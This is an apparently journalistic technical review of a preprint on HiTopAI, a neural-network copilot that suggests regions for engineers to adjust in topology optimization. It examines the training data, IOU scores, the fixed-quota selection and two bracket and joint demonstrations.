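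Length is also an unreliable guide to buckling, because thickness matters even more. By Euler's formula, a member 40 pixels long and 4 thick buckles at a twelfth of the force that buckles one 60 long and 12 thick, if both have the same material and depth. The rule still picks the longer one. A graph that also records thickness, like the one in the 2019 fracture paper, would allow a better rule, though the program would still need the loads to determine which members are in compression.

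Ha and colleagues call their network a human preference model, but so far it has learned only to imitate a program. For these two rules, an engineer could run the program on the draft instead, although the network can still produce an answer when skeletonization fails, which happened for about a quarter of the designs. A network would be more useful for learning real engineers' choices, which the team hopes to collect, because those choices may not follow any rule that can be written down. The same kind of network could learn from them without a new method.

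### One design, six copies

The team enlarged the data set to six times its size by rotating each design by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and mirroring it horizontally and vertically. The correct region rotates or flips with the design, so each new version gets a mask without extra work.

The final set contains 109,722 pairs of pictures and masks, which is 18,287 designs with six pairs each. Ha and colleagues write that 24,000 designs remained after the connectivity test, but that would give 144,000 pairs. The figure is probably a slip, because they also give 24,000 as the number left after the earlier removal of designs without distinct parts. Applying the 76.0% success rate to 24,000 designs gives 18,240, close to 18,287.

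| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| TopoDiff designs | 30,000 |
| Designs with distinct parts | about 24,000 |
| Designs with a connected graph, from the number of pairs | 18,287 |
| Pairs after turning and mirroring | 109,722 |
| Pairs for training | 76,806 |
| Pairs for validation | 10,972 |
| Pairs for testing | 21,944 |

The two filters removed 39% of the designs, mostly those with unclear members or awkward shapes. The test set went through the same filters, so it contains few of the cases that are hardest to interpret.

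The copies could also make the test score higher than the network would get on new designs. If one version of a design is in the training set and another is in the test set, the network has already trained on the same layout in a different orientation. A network of this type doesn't automatically treat a rotated picture as the same picture, so the copy doesn't completely reveal the answer, but it could still help.

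Ha and colleagues don't explain whether they kept all six versions of each design in the same set. The test set's 21,944 pairs are not a multiple of six, so at least one design must have versions both in the test set and outside it. The training set has 76,806 pairs, exactly six times 12,801, so it could consist of complete sets of six, in which case only the validation and test sets would share any design.

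Shuffling all the pairs individually, splitting them 70/10/20 and adding the leftover pair to the training set would also give the same totals. Almost every test picture would then have another version of itself in the training set. Each test picture has five other versions, each with a 70% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that none of them is there is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

Even if the versions were kept together, the test designs would still use the same 42 arrangements of supports as the training designs. Mazé and Ahmed set aside 1,000 other designs with five new arrangements to test TopoDiff. The average compliance of its structures was 4.4% worse than that of conventional designs when the arrangements were familiar, and 18.4% worse when they were new. TopoDiff had a harder task than HiTopAI's network, but the gap shows that a network can do much worse on new supports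 than a test on familiar ones would suggest.

### A network that shrinks the picture and restores it

The network is a U-Net, a design that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced in *U-Net* (2015) to label every pixel of a microscope image. They wanted it to learn from few examples, in one case only 30 annotated images. They stretched and distorted those images to create more, much as HiTopAI's developers rotate and mirror theirs.

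Labelling a pixel requires both its surroundings, which show that it belongs to a long bar, and fine detail, which shows where the bar's edge lies. A U-Net captures the surroundings by shrinking the picture. In HiTopAI's version, small filters scan the 128 by 128 picture and produce 16 maps, each showing where a simple pattern occurs. The network then halves the maps' width and height by keeping the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, and detects larger patterns made up of the small ones. After three halvings, it has 128 maps of 16 by 16 cells, and each cell corresponds to 8 by 8 pixels of the original picture.

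At that point the network has lost the exact edges, so the second half doubles the size three times, back to 128 by 128. At each size, it combines the enlarged maps with a copy of the maps from the first half, which still contain the detail. The last layer reduces everything to one score per pixel. The network is named after the letter U, which the two halves form in diagrams.

HiTopAI's version is small, with about half a million adjustable numbers if its filters are 3 by 3 pixels, as in the original. Under the same assumption, each pixel's score depends only on a window little more than 90 pixels wide, centred on that pixel. The score at one end of a horizontal member 60 pixels long therefore doesn't depend on the other end, and the network can't directly compare bars in opposite corners of the picture. This means it can't measure every member and pick the longest, as the labelling program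 does, though it can learn what a long bar typically looks like.

Training adjusts the network's numbers to reduce a penalty, the binary cross-entropy. For one pixel it is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the pixel is in the mask and 0 if it is not, and p is the probability that the network assigns to its being in the mask. For a pixel in the mask, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The penalty rewards hedging where the labels are close to arbitrary. Suppose a design has two members of nearly equal length and the network can't tell which one the program marked. The lowest average penalty then comes from giving the pixels of both a probability of about 0.5.

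Ha and colleagues used 70% of the pairs to adjust the network, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Training could run for up to 1,000 passes through the data, but it stopped once the validation penalty had gone 25 passes without improving by at least 0.01. Training took 3.8 hours. To keep the network from memorizing its examples, the team randomly switched off 15% of certain intermediate values during training. The trained network had trouble with members on the edge of the design space, which the team solved by adding a border of 10 void pixels to each picture.

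### From scores to an ellipse

When HiTopAI pauses, the network gives every pixel of the draft a score between 0 and 1. The software keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, finds the largest connected cluster among them and fits the smallest ellipse that encloses it.

The copilot always suggests a region because it first keeps the 10% of pixels to which the network gives the highest probabilities, even if those probabilities are all low. A fixed threshold, such as a probability of 0.5, would let it make no suggestion when nothing in the draft resembles its training examples. The engineer always sees an ellipse, with no indication of how strongly the network's scores support it.

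The fixed 10% share also sets the size of the selection in advance. In a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, it is about 1,638 pixels, but the labelling ellipse for a 60-pixel member covers only about 942, including any void inside it. Whenever the longest member is shorter than about 79 pixels, the cut keeps more pixels than the correct mask can contain. The extra pixels often fall on material next to the member or on another long bar.

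Choosing the largest cluster removes stray pixels and separate bars, but surplus material that touches the main cluster stays and makes the ellipse bigger. Because the choice depends on size alone, a thick bar with somewhat lower scores can become the suggestion instead of a slim bar with the highest scores.

The mask contains only solid material, so even a perfect set of pixels wouldn't reproduce the ellipse that the labelling program drew. For a straight bar 60 pixels long and 6 thick, the smallest enclosing ellipse by area is about 85 by 8.5 pixels, much narrower than the labelling program's 60 by 20. With the gradual transition of the 2023 HiTop, an engineer would probably have to widen this ellipse. The suggestion takes about 0.1 seconds to appear.

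## How often does it pick the right region?

Ha and colleagues tested their two networks on the 21,944 pictures they had set aside, comparing the pixels marked by each network with those marked by the labelling program. No engineer marked these designs, so a "right" answer is one that agrees with the program. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.58 for the longest member and 0.45 for the node that joins the most members. They don't report how often the suggested ellipse landed on the correct member or node, which can't be calculated from these scores.

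### Measuring the overlap

The score is intersection over union (IOU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and correct regions divided by the number in either. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete miss scores 0. Suppose the correct region has 100 pixels and the network marks 120, of which 80 are correct. Together the two regions cover 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 pixels, so the IOU is 80/140, or about 0.57. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) lists IOU among the most common measures for this kind of comparison.

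IOU is a strict measure. A rectangle of the right size and shape, shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, scores only 0.6. A gentler measure, the share of pixels labelled correctly, would be misleading because most of the picture lies outside the region. If the correct region fills 800 of the 16,384 pixels, a network that marks nothing still labels about 95% of them correctly. According to *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023), PASCAL VOC, an early image recognition contest, switched to IOU in 2008 because its 2007 measure didn't penalize pixels marked by mistake, which encouraged networks to mark too much.

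Ha and colleagues give no baseline, but one is easy to estimate. If a picture is 40% solid and the correct region covers 800 pixels, marking all the material would score 0.12, and marking a random tenth of the picture would score about 0.03. The networks clearly learned a good deal about the two rules.

### An average that doesn't fit

Ha and colleagues also report the spread of scores for the longest member. Only 2.9% of the test designs score above 0.80, and 16.0% score 0.20 or less. Another 38% score between 0.3 and 0.5, which they call the most frequent result. The remaining 43.1% must score either between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.5 and 0.8. Ha and colleagues also give a median of 0.38, but don't make clear whether it is for the designs scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 or for the whole test set.

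These figures are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.58. Suppose that every design gets the highest score its group allows, and that 0.38 is the median of the middle group, so half of that group can score at most 0.38.

| Group | Share of designs | Highest possible score | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or less | 16.0% | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| 0.3 to 0.5, lower half | 19.0% | 0.38 | 0.072 |
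| 0.3 to 0.5, upper half | 19.0% | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| Above 0.80 | 2.9% | 1.00 | 0.029 |
| All others | 43.1% | 0.80 | 0.345 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.573 |

The average therefore can't exceed about 0.57. Rounding could just about close the gap to 0.58, but only if nearly every design were at the top of its range. A more realistic guess is that each group is at the middle of its range and all the unlisted designs are between 0.5 and 0.8, which gives an average of 0.47. If 0.38 is instead the median of the whole test set, the highest possible average falls to about 0.555.

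Ha and colleagues may have computed the average IOU and the groups in different ways. Wang and colleagues distinguish between averaging the scores of separate pictures and pooling the pixels of all the pictures before dividing. Suppose the regions in one picture share 800 pixels out of a combined 1,000, and those in another share 20 out of 200. The separate scores, 0.8 and 0.1, average 0.45, while pooling gives 820/1,200, or 0.68. Pooling gives more weight to large regions, and Wang and colleagues found that it typically produces higher values. Separate scores are more useful for judging a copilot, because an engineer sees one draft at a time. Whatever the explanation, 0.58 is a poor guide to the typical case, because the most frequent scores lie between 0.3 and 0.5.

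### What the scores look like on a design

In the preprint's examples, scores of 0.97 come from designs with one obvious longest member, where the marked pixels and the mask are almost identical.

At 0.38, the designs tend to have several members of similar length. The network marks more than one of them, but the mask contains only the one the program measured as longest. In all three examples Ha and colleagues show, the correct region lies inside the network's largest cluster, so the suggested ellipse contains it. They expect the engineer would want to adjust the ellipse in two of these cases. In the third, discarding the stray pixels already brings the suggestion close to the correct region.

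A score of 0.00 means the network and the program chose entirely different parts of the design. Ha and colleagues mainly blame the labels. In one of their three examples, the program seems to have picked the wrong member, and the other two designs consist of a few thick parts that are difficult to reduce to lines. That explanation is plausible for these three, but about 3,500 test designs score 0.20 or less, and nobody has counted how many of those scores come from faulty labels and how many from the network's mistakes.

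Complete misses are common in segmentation generally. Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks on 12 collections of photographs and found that the worst cases usually scored far below the average. On one collection, the networks averaged between 46 and 60%, yet all of them scored zero on the hardest 1% of cases. The U-Net they tested also ranked lower when they counted only the hardest 5%. Even so, HiTopAI has too many low scores to dismiss them as a few unusual designs.

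### A tenth of the picture, whatever the design

Some of the low scores may come from the fixed 10% cut rather than from the labels or the network, because the cut marks about 1,638 of the 16,384 pixels whatever the size of the correct region. Ha and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

Take a longest member of 64 pixels, half the width of the picture. The labelling program's ellipse is 64 pixels long and a third as wide, so it covers

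π/4 × 64 × 64/3 ≈ 1,072 pixels

Even if the network ranks all 1,072 of these pixels above every other pixel, the software still has to mark another 566 to reach its quota of 1,638, so the IOU can't exceed 1,072/1,638, or 0.65.

The actual limit is usually lower, because the mask leaves out any empty space inside the ellipse. If the ellipse contains only a straight bar 10 pixels thick, the mask has about 616 pixels and the highest possible score is 0.38. The limit changes with the member's length as follows.

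| Length of longest member, in pixels | Highest IOU if the ellipse is completely solid | Highest IOU if it contains only a bar 10 pixels thick |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Most real masks fall between these two columns because the ellipse often also contains parts of neighbouring members. In the first column, the limit drops again at 100 pixels because the ellipse is then bigger than the quota.

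The 0.38 in the table may match the reported median only by coincidence, but the preprint's examples at that score fit the same explanation. When the correct region lies inside the marked one, the IOU is the smaller area divided by the larger, so a score of 0.38 means that the network's region is 2.6 times as large as the correct one. Ha and colleagues attribute the excess to rival members of similar length, but with a fixed quota the network has to mark extra area even when there is no rival.

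The quota also limits how many designs can score well. A design can score above 0.80 only if its correct region covers between about 1,311 and 2,048 pixels, or 8 to 12.5% of the picture. Outside that range, even a network that ranked every pixel perfectly would not exceed 0.80. Whether a design is among the 2.9% above 0.80 may therefore depend as much on the size of its correct region as on the quality of the network.

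For the node rule, the quota can instead be too small. A circle with a radius of 40 pixels covers about 5,027 pixels. If half of them are solid, the mask has around 2,513, but the software marks at most 1,638 of those, which again limits the score to 0.65.

Two details could change these limits. If Ha and colleagues scored only the largest cluster instead of all the marked pixels, separate patches of excess would not count and the scores could be higher. They also add a border of 10 void pixels to each picture. If that border counts towards the 10%, the quota would be about 2,190 pixels, and the limit for a 64-pixel member with a completely solid ellipse would fall from 0.65 to 0.49.

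Scoring the same predictions with a fixed probability cutoff, such as 0.5, would separate the network's errors from those caused by the quota. An engineer would learn even more from the share of designs in which the suggested ellipse covers the correct member and little else.

### Does a rough suggestion do the job?

Ha and colleagues respond to the modest scores by arguing that predictions need to be good but not perfect, because the engineer can correct or reject the ellipse. The argument is convincing when the ellipse is on the right member but too large or slightly off-centre. In their bracket demonstration, the user corrected such an ellipse in 15 seconds.

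HiTopAI is less convincing when it puts the ellipse on the wrong member, because the engineer then has to notice the mistake. An engineer who can reliably spot a bad suggestion least needs a copilot, while a beginner may accept the wrong ellipse and spend several minutes on a rerun that doesn't help.

The scores also don't measure whether the copilot saves time, which depends mainly on whether it reduces the number of reruns. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that they measured pixel similarity, not how many attempts users need or how good their designs are. An experiment could have engineers work on the same drafts with the copilot's ellipses, with deliberately misplaced ones and with none. That would test whether engineers correct the errors and whether good suggestions speed them up.

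Agreement between engineers would also be a better benchmark than a perfect IOU of 1. If two experienced engineers typically marked regions with an IOU of 0.6, a network that scored 0.58 against either of them would agree with that engineer about as closely as the other engineer does, but the same score would be poor if the engineers typically reached 0.9.

Before the preprint, Wang (2025) made a first attempt to collect such choices in *Data Acquisition for Enhancing Human-Informed Topology Optimization*, a graduate thesis supervised by Carstensen. Wang built an online survey that shows people optimized designs and records what they would change and why. The 13 professionals and engineering students who took part tended to focus on similar regions, even when their reasons differed, but Wang cautions that the sample is too small for statistical conclusions. If the pattern holds, a network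 could learn where engineers look without being given their reasons. It would still be unclear whether they look at the longest member or the busiest node.

### Structures outside the data set

All the scores above come from square designs of the same family as the training data. Ha and colleagues also tried the node network on other problems, starting with a square cantilever loaded a quarter of the way up its free side. The network marked the most connected node, which joins three members. They then tried an L-shaped bracket and some problems from the TopOpt game, which sets its players unconventional design challenges. Some of these design spaces were up to one and a half times as long as they were wide. In the two further examples they show, the network again marked the most connected node, which joins five members.

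These trials are closer to actual use than the main test because the pictures were drafts from round 50. The network can evidently handle at least some unfinished designs. The longest-member network also found its target in the bracket demonstration, where material filled only 20% of the space, less than in any training design.

However, the evidence is limited to a handful of cases, and Ha and colleagues don't give scores or explain how they chose them. They also describe the five-member nodes as clearly defined, which makes these cases easier than designs with several nearly equal candidates. Success on oblong designs may not extend to the longest-member rule either. If the software squeezes an oblong picture into a square, a different member may become the longest, even though each node keeps the same number of members.

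For a larger test, the labelling program could have marked the designs with unfamiliar supports that Mazé and Ahmed used to test TopoDiff. The network's average IOU on those designs would have shown how much accuracy it loses when the supports change.

### Two members from a network trained on one

Ha and colleagues also gave the longest-member network drafts for two more problems, a force inverter (a mechanism that turns a push in one direction into a movement in the opposite direction) and a beam held by a pin at each end. In each draft, two members have lengths within 10% of each other. To the researchers' surprise, the network marked both members, even though every mask in the training data marks a single selection. They call this emergent and conclude that the network is learning "deep structural patterns" instead of merely copying its labels.

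The fixed quota could produce at least part of this effect. Suppose each of the two bars accounts for 616 pixels and the network scores one clearly higher. After marking all of that bar, the software still has 1,022 pixels to mark, and it picks those with the next highest scores. If they belong to the second bar, that bar is marked just like the first, however low its scores were. The final image is black and white, so it doesn't show whether the network scored the two bars equally or scored one much lower.

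Ordinary training could explain the rest, because the penalty is lower when the network divides its probability between members of nearly equal length. The mirrored copies strengthen this tendency. If a training design is symmetrical and its longest member is off-centre, its mirrored copy is the same picture with the mask on the opposite member, so the best the network can do is divide its probability between the two. Together, the two copies show that either member is a valid choice, though no single mask includes both.

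The network must have learned to score two long members above everything else in the draft. It could do that by giving higher scores to pixels that look like part of a long bar, without comparing the members or recognizing a tie. The raw probabilities would help show whether it recognizes ties, as would tests on drafts in which the second-longest member is only, say, 60% as long as the first. If the software still marks both members in those drafts, the quota is the more likely cause.

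The same behaviour appears in the main test, where it counts as an error. Many of the designs that score around 0.38 do so because the network marked several long members and the mask contained only one. If the network marked exactly two members of equal size and the mask contained one of them, the IOU would be 0.5.

The engineer may never see the second member marked. If the two members are separate, only the larger cluster of pixels gets an ellipse. If they meet at a node, they form a single cluster, and the ellipse encloses both members and whatever lies between them.

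## What did the two demonstrations show?

Ha and colleagues took two structures from draft to finished design in HiTopAI. In one, a bracket, the user thickened the longest member, and the buckling load rose 39%. In the other, the user marked a crowded joint, and the number of members meeting there fell from six to five. These are the only finished HiTopAI designs in the preprint.

### The bracket, step by step

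The design space is the L shape from HiTop's 2023 fillet example, on the same grid of 150 by 150 elements. The cutout at the upper right takes up 60% of the square's width and height, which leaves an upright 60 elements wide and a foot 60 elements high. Material may fill 20% of the space, and the minimum feature size starts at 4 everywhere.

In the standard version of this problem, a support holds the top of the upright and a load pulls down at the end of the foot. The load stretches the inner side of the upright and compresses the outer side. If two bars run along the edges of the upright, 60 elements apart, the load acts 90 elements beyond the inner bar. To balance the moments, the outer bar must carry 90/60 = 1.5 times the load in compression. A long bar under that much compression is clearly at risk of buckling.

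After 50 rounds, the draft had a clear longest member, which was in compression. The network marked it, and the suggested ellipse appeared within 0.1 seconds. The ellipse didn't quite cover the member, so the user spent 15 seconds adjusting it, then raised the minimum feature size inside it from 4 to 12. When the algorithm reran the design with the new size map, the long member came out thicker, and material elsewhere shifted to make room for it. The whole session took 344 seconds.

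Ha and colleagues then calculated the linear buckling loads in Abaqus, a commercial simulation program. The initial design buckled at 0.00662 times the applied load, and its longest member gave way first. The final design buckled at 0.00920 times the load, which is 39% higher.

The two buckling loads have no practical meaning because their units are artificial. The optimization sets the stiffness of solid material to 1, whereas steel has a stiffness of about 200,000 newtons per square millimetre, so both brackets appear to collapse under less than 1% of their load. A linear buckling load rises in proportion to the material's stiffness, so the 39% would be the same in steel or plastic.

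The final bracket also buckles in a different shape. By Euler's formula, a bar needs to be only 12% thicker to carry 39% more load before it buckles, but the user had tripled the minimum size. Some other part has probably replaced the thickened member as the weak point. An engineer could mark that part next and run the design again.

### From buckling load to strength

A higher buckling load makes a bracket stronger only if the bracket would otherwise fail by buckling. A hinged bar of ordinary structural steel yields before it buckles unless it is more than about 26 times as long as it is thick. Even a member running the full 150 elements of the bracket's height would have to be less than 6 elements thick to buckle first. The draft's long member may have been that thin, since the minimum feature size was 4. The thickened member was probably thicker than that, so a steel version of the final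 bracket might yield before it reached its new buckling load.

In a plastic that can strain by 2% before yielding, a bar will buckle first if it is more than about 6 times as long as it is thick. The improvement would matter more there.

The direction of buckling also matters. If the Abaqus model was flat, like the design, its bars could bend only within the plane of the drawing. A real bracket cut from thin plate can also bow out of that plane. A bar's resistance to bowing out grows only in proportion to its width in the drawing, while its resistance to buckling within the plane grows with the cube of that width.

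Another known weakness of the L-shape is the stress at its inner corner, which Ha and Carstensen used HiTop to reduce in 2023. The new demonstration includes no stress figures. Thickening the long member moved material around the whole bracket, so the peak stress at the corner could have risen or fallen.

### A draft as the baseline

The 39% buckling figure depends on which bracket the final one is compared with. According to the preprint's figure caption, the initial design is the layout after 50 rounds, with a buckling load of 0.00662. The time comparison uses a different baseline, a conventional run that continued until it converged. If the caption is accurate, the buckling comparison is between a finished design and an unfinished one.

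The difference could be large. Suppose the long bar in the draft is six solid elements thick, with a row of half-dense elements along each side. Because of the penalty, each half-dense element has an eighth of the stiffness of a solid one. If the algorithm later gathers the same material into a bar seven solid elements thick, the bar's resistance to bending rises by 36%, and its buckling load rises with it. A conventional run could make that improvement by itself in the rounds after the pause.

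This case is deliberately simple. The steep projection in HiTopAI keeps grey edges narrow, but a finished design usually has some grey left. Ha and colleagues don't explain how they turned the densities into an Abaqus model. If they rounded every element to solid or void first, the grey would have had a different effect.

Finishing the run could also lower the buckling load. The algorithm optimizes for stiffness, so it may remove a thin cross-piece that adds little stiffness but braces the long bar at its middle. Without that brace, the bar's free length would double and its buckling load would fall to about a quarter. The draft would then have a higher buckling load than the finished conventional design, and 39% would understate the benefit.

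The caption may be imprecise, since the main text calls the baseline only the "initial TO design" (TO is short for topology optimization). Ha and colleagues timed a converged conventional run, so they must have had the finished bracket and could easily have settled the question by running the same buckling analysis on it. In the 2023 stress test on an L-bracket, Ha and Carstensen did compare two fully converged designs.

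Even with the right baseline, this would be one result from one bracket. The optimizer finds a local optimum, and a slightly different ellipse or feature size could lead it to another layout. Ha and colleagues don't report how the user chose 12, or what happens at 8 or 16. A few more runs, at six minutes each, would show whether 39% is typical for this bracket or lucky.

### Fifteen extra seconds

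The conventional run took 329 seconds and the HiTopAI session took 344, or 15 seconds (about 4.6%) longer. The user spent 15 seconds adjusting the ellipse, which accounts for the entire difference, so none of the extra time is left for the draft.

In the 2023 method, a session runs 50 rounds to produce the draft, then starts a full rerun from uniform material. If the rerun had taken as long as a conventional run, which lasted 329 seconds, the session would have lasted that long plus the time for the draft and the adjustment. Instead, the draft and the rerun together took almost exactly as long as one conventional run.

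This could have happened in several ways. The rerun may have converged sooner than the conventional run, saving about as much time as the first 50 rounds took. Both procedures may have had the same total number of rounds, with the draft's 50 counted towards it. Ha and colleagues may have resumed the draft, although they describe a rerun. Or they may have left the first 50 rounds out of the total time, in which case the true increase is more than 15 seconds.

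How much more depends on the number of rounds in a full run, which the preprint doesn't give. If each round takes the same time, the possibilities look like this:

| Rounds in a full run | Time for the first 50 | Session including them | Increase over 329 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82 seconds | 426 seconds | 30% |
| 400 | 41 seconds | 385 seconds | 17% |
| 1,000 | 16 seconds | 360 seconds | 10% |

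On a small flat bracket, even the largest of these increases is only a minute and a half. How the time is counted matters more on a large three-dimensional problem. A person would still need only seconds or minutes to adjust an ellipse or a box, but the draft would take the same share of a much longer calculation. In a ten-hour run of 400 rounds, the draft would take an hour and a quarter.

Comparing HiTopAI with a single conventional run also favors the conventional method, because that run ends with a design that nobody has corrected. An engineer who disliked the long thin member would have to run the calculation again, and two full runs take 658 seconds. HiTopAI would be 232 seconds faster than that even if its session really took 426 seconds.

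The 344 seconds leave out the buckling analysis, however, and they cover a single attempt that worked.

### The missing stiffness figure

Ha and colleagues give no compliance for either bracket, so readers cannot tell how much stiffness the user gave up for the higher buckling load. The software calculates compliance in every round, so reporting it would have required no extra analysis.

Some loss of stiffness is likely, because the rerun had to meet a stricter size requirement with the same material. Earlier HiTop results vary too widely to give a good estimate of how much. Compliance rose by about 4% in the beam that Ha and Carstensen redesigned in 2023, but by 70%, from 11.08 to 18.86, in the short cantilever whose buckling load doubled. Under a single fixed load, a 70% rise in compliance means that the loaded point moves 70% further.

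If the bracket's loss of stiffness was near 4%, most engineers would accept it for 39% more buckling resistance. A loss near 70% would make the design useless for parts that must not move beyond a set limit, such as a bracket holding a mirror or a bearing. An engineer could restore the stiffness by adding material, but would then need to compare the heavier bracket with a conventional one of the same weight.

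### Six members become five

In the second demonstration, Ha and colleagues took a problem from the TopOpt game, on a grid of 150 by 100 elements, and used the network that finds the node joining the most members. In the draft, that node was at the right-hand support, where six members met. The two closest were only 20.4 degrees apart.

The network marked the node correctly. The user adjusted the suggested ellipse slightly, raised the minimum feature size inside it and reran the design. In the new design, five members met at the joint, and the smallest angle had grown to 40.9 degrees.

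The user had asked only for thicker parts, and the simpler joint followed from the geometry. Two bars of equal thickness that meet at a narrow angle overlap near the node. At 20.4 degrees, the gap between them begins 2.8 bar thicknesses from the node's centre. If the bars are three times as thick, the gap begins three times as far away, and near the node the bars are effectively one block. Keeping both then has little benefit, so the algorithm tends to merge them or move them apart. At 40.9 degrees, the gap begins only 1.4 thicknesses from the centre.

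The joint probably had to lose one of its six members for its smallest angle to reach 40.9 degrees. If the support is on a straight edge of the design space, as supports usually are, all the members must fit within 180 degrees. Six members have five gaps between them, so the smallest gap can't exceed 36 degrees. With five members there are only four gaps, which raises the limit to 45 degrees, and the final joint is close to that.

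Ha and colleagues define a node's complexity as the number of members it connects, and by that measure the improvement is small. The wider angle between members is more impressive. *Minimum Carbon Trusses* (Schemmer and Carstensen, 2026) explains why with two structures in Manhattan. A steel joint at the base of the 270 Park Avenue skyscraper connects only five members but looks complicated because two of them are about 23 degrees apart. The Moynihan Connector, a timber footbridge, has joints with up to seven members, but they look simpler because the members are at least 45 degrees apart. HiTopAI's draft had a tighter angle than the skyscraper joint, and its final design came close to the bridge's spacing.

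The skyscraper joint also shows that builders can make a crowded connection when the project justifies it. The value of a wider angle depends on how the structure is made. Schemmer and Carstensen point out that casting a steel joint sets different limits from welding or bolting one, and that the material matters too. Carstensen told Winn in June that joining parts is easy in 3D printing but not in construction. Removing a member might therefore do almost nothing for a printed version of the structure, but it would give a welder more room to reach between the bars.

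Ha and colleagues didn't build either version of the joint or estimate what it would cost to make. They conclude that the new design is easier to manufacture because it "appears less complex", which is a reasonable inference from the angle. Price quotes from a steel fabricator for both joints would have tested this more directly. Cost is an obstacle, since Schemmer told Winn that contractors often won't take on intricate designs.

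The baseline is again a draft, taken at round 50, when some members may still be faint. The algorithm often removes faint members as it continues, so a conventional run might have ended with five members at the joint without any help. Ha and colleagues don't show the finished conventional design for this problem, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the user's ellipse.

The demonstrations also give figures only for the marked joint. Simplifying one connection may move members to another, so an engineer would want to know the highest number of members at any joint and the smallest angle anywhere in the structure. The demonstrations also don't include figures for the compliance, the buckling load or the time taken.

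### Two results in one sentence

In MIT's November announcement, Winn writes that the system produced more easily manufacturable structures with higher buckling loads while adding only 15 seconds. In the preprint, the higher buckling load and the added 15 seconds are results for the bracket, while the structure from the TopOpt game was the one that became easier to manufacture. The announcement's wording could easily suggest that one structure gained both advantages. The preprint's abstract is clearer because it puts "or" between them.

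| | Bracket | Crowded joint |
|---|---|---|
| Network used | Longest member | Node joining the most members |
| Grid | 150 by 150, with a cutout | 150 by 100 |
| Reported improvement | Buckling load up 39% | Six members reduced to five, smallest angle from 20.4 to 40.9 degrees |
| Time | 344 seconds, against 329 | Not given |
| Compliance | Not given | Not given |

Neither network can propose the other's kind of region except by coincidence. An engineer who wanted a structure that was both more stable and easier to build would have to use one network after the other, or mark one of the regions without a network's help. The two changes could also conflict. Thickening a long member takes material from the rest of the structure, and thickening the area around a node can remove a member that was keeping another from buckling. Ha and colleagues haven't tried combining the two.

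### What the copilot contributed

The optimizer receives only the size map that the user approves. If an engineer had drawn the same final ellipse by hand and entered the same feature size, the result would have been the same bracket, with the same 39% increase in buckling load. The gain is therefore evidence for HiTop, the underlying method, and for thickening a long compressed member. The copilot can only contribute by finding the region faster or by finding one that the engineer would have missed.

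The bracket is a poor test of either. Ha and colleagues assumed from the start that the user would want to change the longest member, which they describe as clearly defined. Someone with that aim could have found it at a glance and drawn an ellipse around it, perhaps in not much more than the 15 seconds the user spent correcting the copilot's ellipse.

The copilot would be more useful on a harder draft, with a dozen similar members and no obvious source of the problem. If its suggestion prevented even one wasted rerun, it would save around five minutes, about 20 times as long as the adjustment took. Ha and colleagues hope for this benefit, but neither demonstration includes an engineer working without the copilot, so the time saved can't be measured.

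Neither demonstration involved a group of users. The preprint refers only to "the user" and doesn't give that person's experience or connection to the project. Unlike a structural engineer new to HiTopAI, a developer would know what the network detects, how far to widen its ellipse and which feature sizes tend to work. Wang surveyed other people about what they would change, but the survey didn't test the copilot.

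Ha and colleagues write that the copilot "cannot independently improve design performance", because it changes neither the objective nor the constraints. They leave engineering judgment and decisions to the person and use the AI to speed up the search for a region.

The mathematics supports this division. The new design will usually be worse than the old one by the algorithm's measure. It can be better only by a standard the calculation leaves out, such as resistance to buckling or ease of welding, and the engineer has to supply that standard.

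Ha and colleagues also suggest that a person and the copilot together could outperform either alone. Researchers could easily test the copilot alone on the bracket by having the software automatically accept its first ellipse and triple the feature size inside. This would take no volunteers and about six minutes of computing, and it would show whether the user's 15 seconds of correction changed the buckling load.

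## When is it better to make the algorithm handle the problem itself?

The bracket's user wanted a higher buckling load, but the algorithm kept minimizing compliance. An engineer can instead have the algorithm maximize the buckling load, or have it minimize compliance while ruling out any design that buckles below a set load. Either way, the engineer doesn't have to guess which member to thicken. The same approach works for stress and, in some kinds of structure, for how hard the joints are to build.

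In 2023, Ha and Carstensen tried both approaches on one structure. Direct optimization gave a much better design, but it took 21 times as long.

### Buckling as the goal

The buckling equation, (K + λK_σ)φ = 0, is an eigenvalue problem, so it has nonzero solutions only for particular values of λ, the eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is a buckling load factor, the multiple of the applied load at which the structure can buckle into the corresponding shape φ. A factor below 1 means the structure can't carry its load.

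To optimize buckling, the computer has to solve this problem again for every intermediate design. Ha and Carstensen used a compact program for this by Ferrari, Sigmund and Guest (2021), in *Topology Optimization with linearized buckling criteria in 250 lines of Matlab*. Each round has five steps:

1. Solve KU = F for the movements, as in ordinary topology optimization.
2. Calculate the stresses from the movements and assemble K_σ.
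3. Solve the eigenvalue problem for the lowest buckling load factors, typically 12 of them.
4. Combine these factors into one number, and compute how it would change if each element gained a little material.
5. Adjust the densities, within limits on volume and compliance.

The program needs several factors because strengthening the structure against its weakest shape eventually makes another shape the weakest. At that point the slope of the lowest factor changes abruptly, which can mislead an optimizer that relies on slopes. The program therefore replaces the lowest factor with a smooth approximation:

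J = μ₁ + (1/ρ) ln Σ exp(ρ(μᵢ − μ₁))

Here μᵢ is 1/λᵢ, μ₁ corresponds to the lowest factor, and ρ sets how heavily the formula weights that factor. Suppose the lowest factor is 5 and ρ is 160, as in the program's examples. A shape with a factor of 5.25 then has 22% as much influence on the slope as the weakest shape, and one with a factor of 10 has almost none. Minimizing J raises the lowest factor while taking account of those just above it.

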